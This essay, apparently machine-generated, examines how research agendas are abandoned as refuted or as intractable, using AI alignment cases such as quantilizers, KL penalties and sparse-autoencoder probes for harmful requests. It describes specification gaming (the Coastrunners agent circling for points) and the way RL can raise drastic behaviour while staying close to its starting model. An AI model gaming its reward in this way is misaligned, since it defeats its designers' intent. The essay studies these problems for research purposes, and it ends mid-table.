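# Abandoned as false or abandoned as intractable: how research agendas are given up and what can be learned from it

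## Rejecting an idea and ceasing to work on it

A research agenda, or framework, is a set of claims, methods and open problems that a group works on over years. Groups give up agendas for two quite different kinds of reason. Evidence or a proof may show that something the agenda depends on is wrong. Or the work may go too slowly, cost more than anyone will pay, or attract too few people, and researchers leave without learning whether the claims were true. The two cases look much the same to an outsider, because the papers stop in both.

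AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, has many proposals in this condition. The field exists because designers can rarely write down everything they want. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners. The program got its highest score by going in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, and it never completed the race. Alignment researchers worry about the same mismatch in far more capable systems, and their proposals aim to prevent it.

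On an online forum where such researchers talk, one participant asked which of these ideas the field had "approximately" abandoned, and offered a list:

- impact measures, which penalize a system for large side effects
- safe optimizers such as quantilizers, which limit how hard a system pursues its goal
- market making, in which one model forecasts what a person will end up believing and another looks for arguments that shift the forecast (the participant conceded that this had only ever been one post)
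- STEM AI, trained on science and engineering and kept away from human psychology
- microscope AI, a model that people study for what it has learned and never allow to act
- cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a system starts out ignorant of its user's goals and learns them from the user's behaviour

Somebody asked whether this meant correctly abandoned, or only that people seemed to have stopped. The answer was "The latter."

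Other replies show that this answer leaves room for different opinions, none of them based on a failed experiment. One person thought CIRL was basically the right idea but hard to make robust when the designers' assumptions are wrong, and agreed that people had largely dropped it. Another still rated microscope AI highly and expected most researchers to turn to it once an upcoming training run looked dangerous. A third doubted that anyone had abandoned it at all, since people now have language models write code and formal proofs that humans can read. One reply described market making as comparable to other schemes for supervising very capable systems, all of which are hard to get working.

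Time matters more in these choices than in most sciences. *How hard a problem is alignment?* compares alignment with steam engine safety and points out that steam engines were useful for quite a while during which they frequently exploded and killed people. Engineers could learn from those explosions. Many alignment researchers doubt that they would get a second try with a system capable of resisting correction, so they want their answer before anyone builds one. Each therefore works with a timeline, meaning the time they expect to remain before AI systems reach a given level of capability. An agenda that needs twenty years suits a researcher who expects thirty but is close to useless to one who expects five, although the difference in timelines does not affect whether its claims are true.

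### Acceptance and pursuit

The philosopher Larry Laudan separated these two judgements in the 1970s. To accept a theory is to treat it as true, and to pursue it is to judge it worth working on. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) takes its description of pursuit from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Pursuing a hypothesis includes stating it precisely, connecting it with other hypotheses, applying it to new areas, and drawing out and testing its consequences. It does not include believing the hypothesis, or even thinking it probable.

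Scientists can believe a theory without pursuing it. Every physiologist accepts that the heart pumps blood around the body in a circuit, and nobody has a research programme to test whether it does. Conversely, an astronomer can spend a career searching for signals from extraterrestrial intelligence without believing that anyone is sending them. According to Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, the search needs a workable method, some likelihood of success, and benefits that outweigh the possible dangers. Researchers can even pursue a model they know to be false. Duerr and Fischer mention Thomas Schelling's model of social segregation, which grossly simplifies how people live but which researchers still find well worth exploring.

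People confuse the two judgements. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, uses cases from sixteenth-century astronomy and twentieth-century geology and biology to argue that scientists who appear to dispute which theory is best now are often disputing which will be best later, or which addresses the questions that matter. A remark such as "quantilizers are dead" is ambiguous in the same way. The speaker may think the idea is wrong, or may only mean that they would not spend next year on it.

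Whether a hypothesis is worth pursuing also depends on who would pursue it and for what purpose. In the general form given by Šešelja and colleagues, it is rational for Y to pursue X if and only if doing so serves a set of goals Z. Y might be a doctoral student or a whole scientific community, and Z might include practical aims as well as knowledge. A hypothesis can easily be worth a large laboratory's time but not a student's, although its truth does not depend on Y or Z.

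### What an agenda claims

An agenda asserts several things at once, so the bare report that it failed carries little information. It helps to split it into five claims. The list is a working device and not a standard part of the philosophy of science. Take a town whose reservoir will run dry in three years, and whose council hires geologists to look for groundwater under the valley. The project depends on these claims:

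- Existence: the thing sought is there. An aquifer lies under the valley.
- Method: this way of looking finds it. Test bores along the valley floor will reach the water.
- Sufficiency: finding it solves the problem. The aquifer holds enough drinkable water for the town.
- Comparison: the approach beats its rivals. A well field costs less than a pipeline from the nearest lake.
- Schedule: the work can finish in time with the means available. The council can find the water within three years, on a budget for ten bores.

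An agenda counts as refuted when researchers give it up because evidence or proof tells strongly against one of its core assumptions, as opposed to an auxiliary assumption that they could change after a failed prediction. The refuted assumption may concern existence, method or sufficiency. In a search for drinking water, the assumption that water exists fails if a survey finds solid granite from one end of the valley to the other. The assumption about method fails if the bores miss an aquifer that geologists already know about from another source. The assumption of sufficiency fails if the drillers strike water that is too salty to drink, so the project fails even though existence and method were right.

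The comparison claim is a little different. If the pipeline turns out to cost half as much as the wells, the council has good reason to stop drilling, even though the valley may still be full of fresh water. A rival's success is evidence about how the two options currently compare, but it is not evidence for or against the claims about existence, method and sufficiency.

An agenda is intractable when those responsible judge it unworkable with the time, money, people or tools at hand, whether or not its claims are true. That judgment concerns only the schedule claim. Suppose the council drills four dry holes, drilling costs then double, and it calls the crew home. This may well be the right decision, because the council has to supply the town with water and explaining the dry holes would not do that. But it is an inconclusive stop, meaning that it ends the work without establishing whether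 the ideas, the execution or the difficulty was at fault. There may be no aquifer, the crew may have drilled badly, or the water may lie deeper than anyone could afford to drill.

The four dry holes are evidence against an aquifer, and their strength depends on how often a bore misses an aquifer that is there. Suppose the council began at even odds, and that every bore is dry if there is no aquifer. If nine bores in ten miss an aquifer that is there, the chance of four misses in a row is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and the council should still put the probability of an aquifer at about 40%, which leaves the question open. If only one in two misses, the chance is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, and the probability drops to roughly 6%, which nearly settles it.

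### Gone, or going by another name

Before asking why people dropped an idea, we should check that they did. Quantilization was on the forum list, but one reply argued that AI developers had been doing it for years without meaning to.

*New paper* (2015), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced quantilizers to a wider readership. The paper was by MIRI research fellow Jessica Taylor. An ordinary optimizer picks whichever action scores highest on its goal. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of unremarkable actions, such as actions weighted by how likely a human would be to take them, ranks them by expected score, and picks at random from the top few per cent. Drawing from the top tenth makes any given action at most ten times as likely as it was in the original distribution, so the expected harm from relying on the system is at most ten times the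 expected harm from relying on that distribution. This holds even when nobody has specified what the harms are. Drawing from the top hundredth raises the factor to a hundred.

MIRI acknowledged that quantilizers depend entirely on the choice of starting distribution and do badly in repeated games. The first serious tests had mixed results. Carey gave learning systems a faulty score in three simulated tasks (a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game) and measured how well they did at what the designer really wanted. Quantilizers beat the pure optimizers in all three. The hopping robot was the only task in which they clearly beat systems that merely imitated human players, and they did so only when they copied the very best demonstrations. In pinball, the one task for which the theory provided a guarantee, they did somewhat worse than imitation. Critics have also argued, without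 tests, that the approach is a dead end because humanity may still be in the way of a system whose goal is only a few trillion paperclips. It is reasonable to object that the approach may not be enough, but neither that objection nor the tests refute it.

The forum reply concerned the way developers train language models. They first train a model to predict text and then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which outputs that earn a higher reward become more likely. In the classic recipe they also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

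reward used in training = raw reward − λ · KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for each output to the starting model's. The number λ sets how heavily drift counts. Developers therefore start from a distribution they regard as reasonably safe and optimize only a limited distance away from it, which is also the aim of quantilization. According to the reply, they did this mostly because outputs became incoherent without the penalty, and alignment was at most a minor reason. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) also describes quantilization as closely related to the penalty.

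Quantilizing and limiting the divergence are related, but less closely than the forum reply suggests. A quantilizer that draws from the top tenth makes no action more than ten times likelier, so its divergence can never exceed log 10, about 2.3. But a small divergence does not guarantee that every output's probability rises by only a small factor. Suppose the starting model gives some disastrous output a probability of one in a million, and the new model raises it to one in a hundred while leaving the proportions among all other outputs unchanged. The divergence is then only about 0.08, although the disaster has become ten thousand times likelier. Limiting the divergence still keeps rare outputs fairly rare, but it does not provide the quantilizer's bound on costs.

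Only a weaker relative of quantilization survived, as a penalty used in training. In 2024 Cohen and colleagues wrote that every leading language model had gone through training with such a penalty, but hardly any of the engineers involved were pursuing quantilization as an alignment agenda. They were using the penalty as a tool. eCampusOntario's open textbook *Scientific Method* lists use as a stance towards a theory, alongside acceptance and pursuit.

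That made the penalty easy to drop. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, part of a course on training language models, reports that it is disappearing from 2026 training recipes for models that use tools over many steps. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning. Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have no penalty and no reference model. Lambert's own team, training an agent called TMax, found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and set it to zero. Developers are also relying more on rewards that a program can verify, for example by checking whether an answer is correct. Lambert considers these much less prone to over-optimization than rewards learned from human preferences. These engineering reasons concern whether the penalty helps training, and have little bearing on whether limited optimization would make a very capable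 system safer.

### How long each verdict lasts

A refuted claim stays refuted unless someone overturns the evidence, for example by finding a mistake in the proof or the measurement, but a judgment that a problem is intractable needs revisiting when circumstances change. Consider a council that stopped drilling for water in a valley because of the expense. It ought to look at the valley again if a cheaper drilling rig comes on the market or a wet winter gives the reservoir two more years. It will do so only if someone remembers that the drilling stopped over money, because a council that believes there is no water won't hire the rig. Conversely, if a survey found granite and ruled out a site, but the council recorded the site as "too expensive", it may later pay to drill there.

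Cohen and colleagues give an example of each kind in one paper. They study the case where the starting model is an ideal predictor of people whom the designers trust. In an unprecedented situation, such a predictor cannot rule out that those people would do something simple and drastic, so it gives that behaviour some probability. Reinforcement learning can then raise that probability while diverging little from the predictor. Cohen and colleagues prove that, after an unprecedented event, there is always a way of acting that earns nearly the highest possible reward while the divergence stays below a fixed bound. The bound depends on how short a program can describe the goal, the event and one further quantity, and it contains no term for the amount of training data. More data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but extremely slowly. When they trained the language model Mixtral-8x7B with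 a penalty on divergence, it exploited the predictor's uncertainty as they expected from the theory, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic.

This is a reason to doubt that the penalty is sufficient for very capable systems whose starting model is a predictor of that kind, and a larger budget won't change that. The authors propose replacing the predictor with an imitator that asks for help whenever it is uncertain, and they show that in theory this avoids the problem. But computing such an imitator exactly is infeasible, and in 2024 they had no way to test an approximation. A good approximation would be enough to reopen the question.

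## What it takes to show that a research framework is wrong

Cohen and colleagues could settle their question with a proof. For most agendas, the evidence is less conclusive. Researchers predict a result, run the experiment and see something else. A failed prediction does not by itself show that the idea behind it was wrong, though that is the natural conclusion.

### Which assumption to blame

A core assumption rarely implies anything observable without help. Newton's laws do not imply where a planet will appear tonight until an astronomer adds its position, its speed and the masses of its neighbours. Let C stand for the core assumption, A for all the auxiliary assumptions together, and O for the predicted observation. The argument from a failed prediction then runs:

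1. If C and A are both true, O will occur.
2. O does not occur.
3. Therefore C and A are not both true.

The argument is valid, but it leaves open whether C is false, A is false, or both are. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics early in the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* retells one of his examples, Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. Physicists who thought light was a stream of particles expected it to travel faster in water than in air, and those who thought it was a wave expected the opposite. Light turned out to travel faster in air. Duhem denied that this showed light was not made of particles. The prediction also depended on assumptions about how water acts on the particles, and he thought physicists could have built a particle theory to fit the result if they had cared to.

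Astronomers have been both right and wrong to blame an auxiliary assumption for a failed prediction. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they kept Newton's theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit, they again kept the theory and looked for a planet, which they called Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. There was no such planet, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the discrepancy.

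The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all beliefs. If you are sure there are brick houses on Elm Street and you see none, you can conclude that you were wrong about the houses, that you are on another street, or even that you are hallucinating. Quine held that a person could keep any belief "come what may" by changing enough of the others. He did not think all such changes were sensible. He said people prefer to change as little as they can, and to change their least central beliefs.

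Laudan objected that Quine had shown only which changes are possible, and that ordinary standards of good reasoning exclude most of them. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, likewise blames the supposed problem on a poor account of how evidence supports theories. Quine's defenders can answer that standards of reasoning are beliefs too, and just as open to revision. That reply is serious in a debate about the foundations of knowledge, but it does little to help someone deciding whether to give up an agenda, who has to rely on some standards anyway.

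By ordinary standards, we can often tell which assumption is most likely at fault when a prediction fails. Suppose this time that the geologists of the council looking for water are 90% sure of an aquifer and, independently, 60% sure that their rig can drill deep enough to reach it. If both are true, the bore will strike water. A dry bore lowers the probability of an aquifer only to about 78%, but lowers the probability that the rig is adequate to about 13%. Now suppose the crew had first used the rig successfully in a neighbouring valley, over a known aquifer at the same depth, and so were 99% sure of it. The same dry bore would then lower the probability of an aquifer from 90% to about 8%. Testing the auxiliary assumption (the rig) separately makes the dry bore count strongly against the core assumption (the aquifer).

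### Lakatos's research programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that other philosophers had been judging the wrong thing. In his contribution to Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), he imagined a physicist before Einstein who finds a small planet off its Newtonian course. Instead of giving up Newton's theory, the physicist blames an unseen second planet and asks for a bigger telescope to look for it. When the telescope shows nothing, the physicist suggests that a cloud of dust hides the planet, and a satellite is sent to look for the cloud. When the satellite finds no cloud, the physicist still keeps Newton's theory and wonders whether a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments.

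Lakatos did not think that protecting a theory from contrary evidence was necessarily bad science. He proposed to judge a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. The theories in a programme share a hard core, which researchers agree not to blame when a prediction fails. Instead, they adjust or replace the auxiliary assumptions around it, which Lakatos called the protective belt. They also have a rough plan for improving their models. Newton, for example, first worked out the orbit of a single point-like planet around a fixed sun, knowing that this model was false. He then added more planets, gave them size, and let them attract one another. Evidence against the early versions meant little, because he already intended to replace them.

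A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something that nobody would otherwise expect, and if some of these predictions come true. For example, Halley used Newton's theory to predict when a comet would return decades later, and it came back at about that time. A programme is degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing and its members only explain the failures afterwards. Lakatos's example was Marxism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he complained that Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society, and then found reasons why it had happened in Russia.

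Lakatos denied that anyone could immediately judge a research framework to be wrong, and his best illustration is a theory about atomic weights. In 1815 William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measurements disagreed, and Prout's supporters spent decades improving the purification of their samples. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas, worn down by persistent exceptions, declared the theory to be without foundation. But after 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school realized that atoms of different weights can behave identically in every chemical reaction, so the chemists had been weighing mixtures. Rutherford's collaborator Frederick Soddy compared the chemists' results to the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty. Lakatos concluded that there had never been a rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme, and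 that many chemists had left it because other programmes offered "cheaper successes".

Lakatos did not think degeneration was enough to reject a programme, since a degenerating programme can recover. The objective reason he recognized for rejecting one was a rival that explained its past successes and went on to predict more. But he defined rejecting a programme as deciding to stop working on it, so he did not distinguish between accepting a theory and pursuing it, as Laudan later did. The chemists who left Prout's programme for easier work may have been reasonable to stop pursuing it, even though Stas was wrong about the theory.

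### Why not wait a little longer?

Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, argued in the same volume that Lakatos's standards have no practical force without a time limit, because what looks like degeneration may be the start of a long advance. He asked, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" But any time limit, he added, would condemn some programmes that were about to recover, and Lakatos had made the same objection to methods that reject programmes sooner.

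Lakatos answered that he was appraising research programmes, not advising scientists. In his view, a philosopher can say that a programme is doing badly, but scientists may keep working on it as long as they openly admit its poor record. Feyerabend thought this conceded the argument. He compared Lakatos's position to a police force that can call people criminals but can never arrest them. Lakatos died in 1974 without publishing a full answer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on him still treats the problem as open.

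Judging a research programme early is risky. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's help, argued that the programme explaining IQ differences between groups by their environments was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence that scores had risen greatly between generations of the same populations. Heredity could not explain these rises, and the environmental programme took the lead.

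Deciding whether to accept a framework separately from whether to keep pursuing it removes part of the difficulty. A funder needs a date on which to stop paying, but can set it by considering the money, the alternatives and the deadline. Reaching that date without results is a reason to call the agenda intractable, but not to call it refuted unless sound work would probably have produced results by then.

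Each year without a confirmed surprise weakens the case for waiting on a research programme, but no particular year makes waiting irrational. Suppose that a sound programme has a 20% chance of producing a confirmed surprise in any year, and an unsound one has a 2% chance. If the programme is equally likely to be sound or unsound at the start, the probability that it is sound falls to about 12% after ten years without a surprise, and below 2% after twenty. In practice, nobody knows the real percentages. And if nobody could run a relevant experiment during those years, neither kind of programme could have produced a confirmed surprise, so the lack of one is not evidence against the programme.

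### Stagnant programmes

The case in which nobody can run the experiment is the subject of Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*. Branahl adds a third category to Lakatos's two. A stagnant programme produces no empirical results that would let anyone judge it, and so is neither progressive nor degenerating. It has to meet four criteria:

- Pure theorizing: its members agree that the lack of empirical progress has lasted too long to call the programme progressive.
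- Singularity: no rival is making progress on the same problems, although several programmes can be stuck together.
- Benign limits: what prevents progress is outside the researchers' control.
- Scientific value: the programme still matters enough to keep researchers, funding and public support.

Benign limits include the reach of instruments, the available funding and perhaps human intelligence. Malign limits are faults in the programme itself, such as errors of method or a theory that makes wrong predictions. Branahl also excludes programmes that have answered all their questions and those whose problem was never real.

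The main examples come from physics. Some theories predict particles at energies up to about 10¹⁵ GeV (a unit of energy used in particle physics), while today's colliders reach roughly 10⁴ GeV. A planned successor to the Large Hadron Collider might reach 10⁵ GeV in about forty years. One of these theories may be correct, but no one has a way to find out. String theory and loop quantum gravity, two attempts to unite gravity with quantum theory, are similarly hard to test.

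It is less clear that the category fits an agenda that lacks a theory or enough people. Branahl confines true stagnation to missing experiments, arguing that when no theory explains the data, researchers can always amend the theory or discard it, because nothing seriously hinders them from formulating another. Prout's programme is a counterexample. Its members had decades of careful measurements but lacked the idea that chemically identical atoms could differ in weight, which came from physicists working on something else. Discarding the theory, as Stas did, was a mistake. Branahl also mentions human intelligence as a benign limit, which suggests that a missing theory can hold an agenda back.

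Branahl's strict criteria fit an agenda abandoned for lack of staff even less well. Many active researchers and generous funding count as signs of scientific value, so an agenda that three people worked on until their grant ended would probably count as insignificant. Branahl relaxes this in a closing discussion of science as a whole, which allows for promising programmes that get little attention for sociological reasons. The singularity criterion is also hard to meet in AI alignment, where many proposals compete. Once a rival makes progress, Branahl counts a stalled programme as degenerating relative to it.

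Calling a programme "stagnant" also praises it more than the evidence supports. Branahl describes a stagnant programme as one that nobody can evaluate, but also says that calling it stagnant confirms that its methods are sound and promising. We can't know that only outside limits are holding a programme back unless we already know that nothing is wrong with the programme itself. "Intractable" is a safer word for agendas that lack a theory or staff, because it leaves open whether the approach was any good.

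### Agendas that make no predictions

Some agendas only propose a way of working, such as understanding the problem mathematically before building anything. A proposal is neither true nor false, so no observation can contradict it. If ten years of work yield little, its supporters can say that the problem is hard or that too few people tried.

Lakatos came across this difficulty in philosophy before he applied his ideas to science. Rudolf Carnap set out to show how observations give a scientific theory partial support. Each problem he solved produced new ones, and by the end he was writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Carnap's programme predicted no observations, so Lakatos asked whether the problems it solved were at least as interesting as the one it started with. He thought they were not, and that Carnap was mostly solving problems of his own making. This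 is a useful warning sign, but it depends on a judgment of what is interesting, so an admirer of Carnap could reasonably disagree.

It is better to ask what must be true for the proposal to be worth following. Each of an agenda's five claims can be tested in some way, even if its supporters have never written them down.

The existence claim is the hardest to test by searching, because a failed search may only show that the method was poor. Refuting it takes either a search that covers every place the thing could be or a proof that it cannot exist. For example, if an agenda seeks a procedure with four desirable properties, a proof that no procedure can have all four would refute the claim without any experiment.

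Researchers can test the method claim by applying the method where they already know the answer from another source, as the council's crew did when they tried their rig over a known aquifer. An independent answer can be hard to find. *Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2021) examines theories that predict what someone is experiencing from their brain activity. If a theory predicts that a person is seeing a cat, researchers need a separate way to check what the person is seeing, and they usually rely on the person's own report.

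Kleiner and Hoel show that comparing a theory's predictions about experience with people's reports can go wrong in two ways. If the reports are independent of the internal activity that the theory uses, one could replace the brain with a different system that gives the same reports but for which the theory predicts a different experience. Any theory with reasonably informative predictions is then false from the start. If the reports determine the predictions, the two can never disagree, so no result could refute the theory. A similar problem affects tests of sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to pick out interpretable concepts inside language models, because there is seldom an independent list of the concepts that a model really uses.

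Researchers can test sufficiency before an agenda succeeds by assuming that it has and checking whether the original problem would remain. The council could test water from a neighbour's well in the same rock for salt before drilling. In their proof, Cohen and colleagues did the theoretical equivalent by assuming an ideal starting model and examining whether the penalty on drift would then be enough.

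Testing the comparison claim means trying the agenda and its rivals on the same tasks with the same resources, and including the simplest rival available. Carey's tests show why the simplest rival matters, because quantilizers looked much better against pure optimizers than against systems that only imitated people.

Testing the schedule claim requires dated milestones, written down before the work begins. A missed date refutes the schedule, but it counts against the other claims only to the extent that a sound agenda would have been likely to meet that date.

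### Degrees of refutation

The strongest reason to call an agenda refuted is a disproof of a claim it needs. This can be a mathematical proof, or a measurement whose auxiliary assumptions researchers have checked separately. Even then, researchers have to ask exactly what the disproof covers. Lakatos discussed the conjecture that in any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The general conjecture is false, but mathematicians can keep it for solids without hollows or tunnels. An agenda that relied on the general conjecture survives if the narrower claim is enough for its purposes. Similarly, the proof by Cohen and colleagues leaves open whether the penalty is good enough for systems much weaker than the ones they considered.

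Repeated failure of predictions stated in advance is weaker evidence, though it can become very strong. Stating predictions in advance stops supporters from choosing their auxiliary assumptions after seeing the result. The failures also need to be independent. Suppose that the council, still 90% sure of an aquifer, drills three dry bores with three different rigs, and that each rig independently has a 60% chance of being adequate. The probability of an aquifer falls to about 37%. If it drills all three with one rig, which is adequate for every bore or for none, the probability is 78%, the same as after a single dry bore. The evidence against Prout had this weakness, because the many careful measurements all relied on the assumption that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements.

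A rival's steady success on the same problems is usually the weakest ground for concluding that a framework is wrong, and how much it shows depends on whether the two are compatible. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity cannot both be exactly right, so when Einstein's theory explained a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, that was evidence against Newton's. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy for decades, but until then had regarded it as one unsolved problem among many. Two ways of making an AI system safer, by contrast, can both work. If one keeps producing better results, researchers have good reason to leave the other, but they have refuted only the claim that the one they left was the better choice.

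## Sparse autoencoders, an agenda cut back after tests

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind cut back their work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool for finding interpretable concepts inside language models, in large part because a simpler tool that needed much less compute outperformed them. This is one of the best-documented cutbacks in AI alignment. The researchers published what they had expected, what they measured and what they still could not explain, so outsiders can check which of the agenda's claims the evidence affects.

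### From neurons to dictionaries

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and changes them layer by layer. Within each layer, thousands of units called neurons each compute one number. Early interpretability researchers studied image-recognition networks by trying to find out what made each neuron active, but some neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The most famous one, in InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

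Language models looked less interpretable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic scored the neurons of a small model for interpretability on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure.

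The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a direction, which is a particular pattern of activity across many neurons. The patterns overlap, but they rarely interfere because only a few concepts are active at once. Each neuron would then take part in many unrelated patterns, so studying it alone would reveal little.

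An SAE is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It learns to rewrite each list of activations, x, as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a dictionary entry, which is a direction the SAE has learned, and each z is the strength with which that entry is active. If x̂ is the rewritten version of x, training in the standard recipe minimizes

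‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The squared error keeps the rewriting accurate, and the penalty weighted by λ drives most of the z's to zero. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries of 73,728 entries to rewrite lists of 2,304 activations from the small language model Gemma-2-2B, with 80 to 320 entries active at a time. Researchers hoped that each entry would stand for something a person could name, and early SAEs did produce entries for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology.

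The SAE agenda included all five kinds of claim. The first was that a model's activity consists of distinct features, each corresponding to a concept (existence), and the second was that training for accuracy and sparsity finds those features (method). The third was that knowing the features would let people detect deception or explain a strange failure (sufficiency). The last two were that SAEs would do this better than simpler tools (comparison) and that a little more refinement would be enough to get there (schedule).

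Without an independent list of a model's features, nobody could check the method claim directly, so researchers mostly tracked how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs into a language model, so that later layers received only the SAE's reconstructions, usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao, who had trained SAEs on GPT-4, broadly agreed and suggested also measuring whether people can explain when an entry becomes active, so that progress would mean improving on both measures together. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality".

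### A test on harmful requests

Nanda and his colleagues decided to judge SAEs by whether they helped with a task that was not itself about interpretability. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to be useful for ambitious purposes, they should already make something new possible, or at least come close to the best simple method.

Smith and colleagues chose the task of recognizing when a user asks a model for something harmful. The simple method was a linear probe, which gives a weight to every activation at some point in the model, adds up the weighted activations and classifies the request by the total. A linear probe takes little compute to train but needs labelled examples. The SAE version, a sparse probe, used only a few dictionary entries. They predicted that sparse probes would do better on unfamiliar kinds of request. They thought a linear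 probe, with so many activations to weigh, could easily pick up accidental patterns in the training examples, whereas a sparse probe would have to rely on the few concepts that mattered.

For training, they combined a standard set of harmful requests with a set of harmless ones. They disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, wordings designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. They also embedded some harmful-looking text in innocent tasks, such as counting its words. This gave them 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. They then tested the probes on another 3,850 examples from other datasets, using two jailbreaks and two innocent tasks that had not appeared in training. One of these tasks was to repeat the text in capitals. All the probes used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a model tuned for chat.

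The team scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and validation and 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. Probes that used a single dictionary entry did much worse and failed to fit even the training examples. Sparse probes with around 20 entries fitted the training examples and did well on new examples of the same kind. But they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar examples, although the team had predicted the opposite.

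The team then checked whether the test had been unfair to SAEs. The original SAEs had learned from general text instead of chat conversations, so the team trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half of the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. These probes scored 0.048 lower than a probe on the original activations when tested on unfamiliar examples, but only 0.002 lower on familiar ones, which suggests that the SAE was discarding information relevant to harmful intent.

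The test favored the linear probe in one respect. While using SAEs to inspect an early version of the data, the team noticed that one of the best entries for telling the two sets apart responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed this and similar flaws before training the final probes, so the linear probe benefited from corrections that SAEs had made possible.

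### Why the prediction failed

Smith and colleagues considered several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. Or it may be such a combination, but the SAEs learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. The dictionary may also contain accidental patterns alongside relevant concepts, in which case restricting a probe to a few entries would not stop it from relying on the accidental ones. Better training could fix an SAE that learns concepts badly, but it could not help if the concept people care about is not built from a few simpler ones. The team guessed that several of these problems were present.

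They also said that, in hindsight, they were less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. This weakens the result as evidence against the agenda, which may never have implied that prediction. The remaining evidence is still quite damaging. If SAEs isolated the concepts people want to monitor, a single entry for harmful intent should have done at least moderately well, but it failed even on the data used to choose it.

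Other tests supported this result. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared sparse probes with ordinary ones on many datasets. Smith and colleagues report that the sparse probes outperformed ordinary ones only rarely, when many of the labels were wrong or perhaps when there was little data. They did better on simple concepts that closely matched a single entry. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that researchers could detect flaws in a dataset without SAEs, by looking at the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary probe. Other groups got poor results using SAEs to remove knowledge from a model or to steer its behaviour. An Anthropic team, however, found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biological misuse.

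Smith and colleagues thought that no single failure was decisive, since nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs best. But if SAEs were a great step forward, it should not have been so hard to find realistic tasks on which they outperformed other methods. This is a good argument against the SAEs of 2024 and 2025. It is weaker against learned dictionaries in general, because most of the failures involved SAEs trained in similar ways, and a shared training fault could have caused them all.

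### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues dealt with the lack of a list of features by building artificial data in which they knew every feature. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding about 20 of them. Then they trained four leading types of SAE on these data, with dictionary size and sparsity set to the correct values.

In the easiest version, where every feature was equally common, three of the four types reconstructed the data moderately well, accounting for about 67% of the variance, but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which allows the same number of active entries for every data point, recovered 99.9% of the features. In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four types then accounted for about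 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the standard measures of quality could detect such a failure in a real language model. They trained SAEs with one part held at random values, or close to them, and compared them with fully trained ones:

| Measure | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
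|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of entries, scored automatically | 0.87 | 0.90 |
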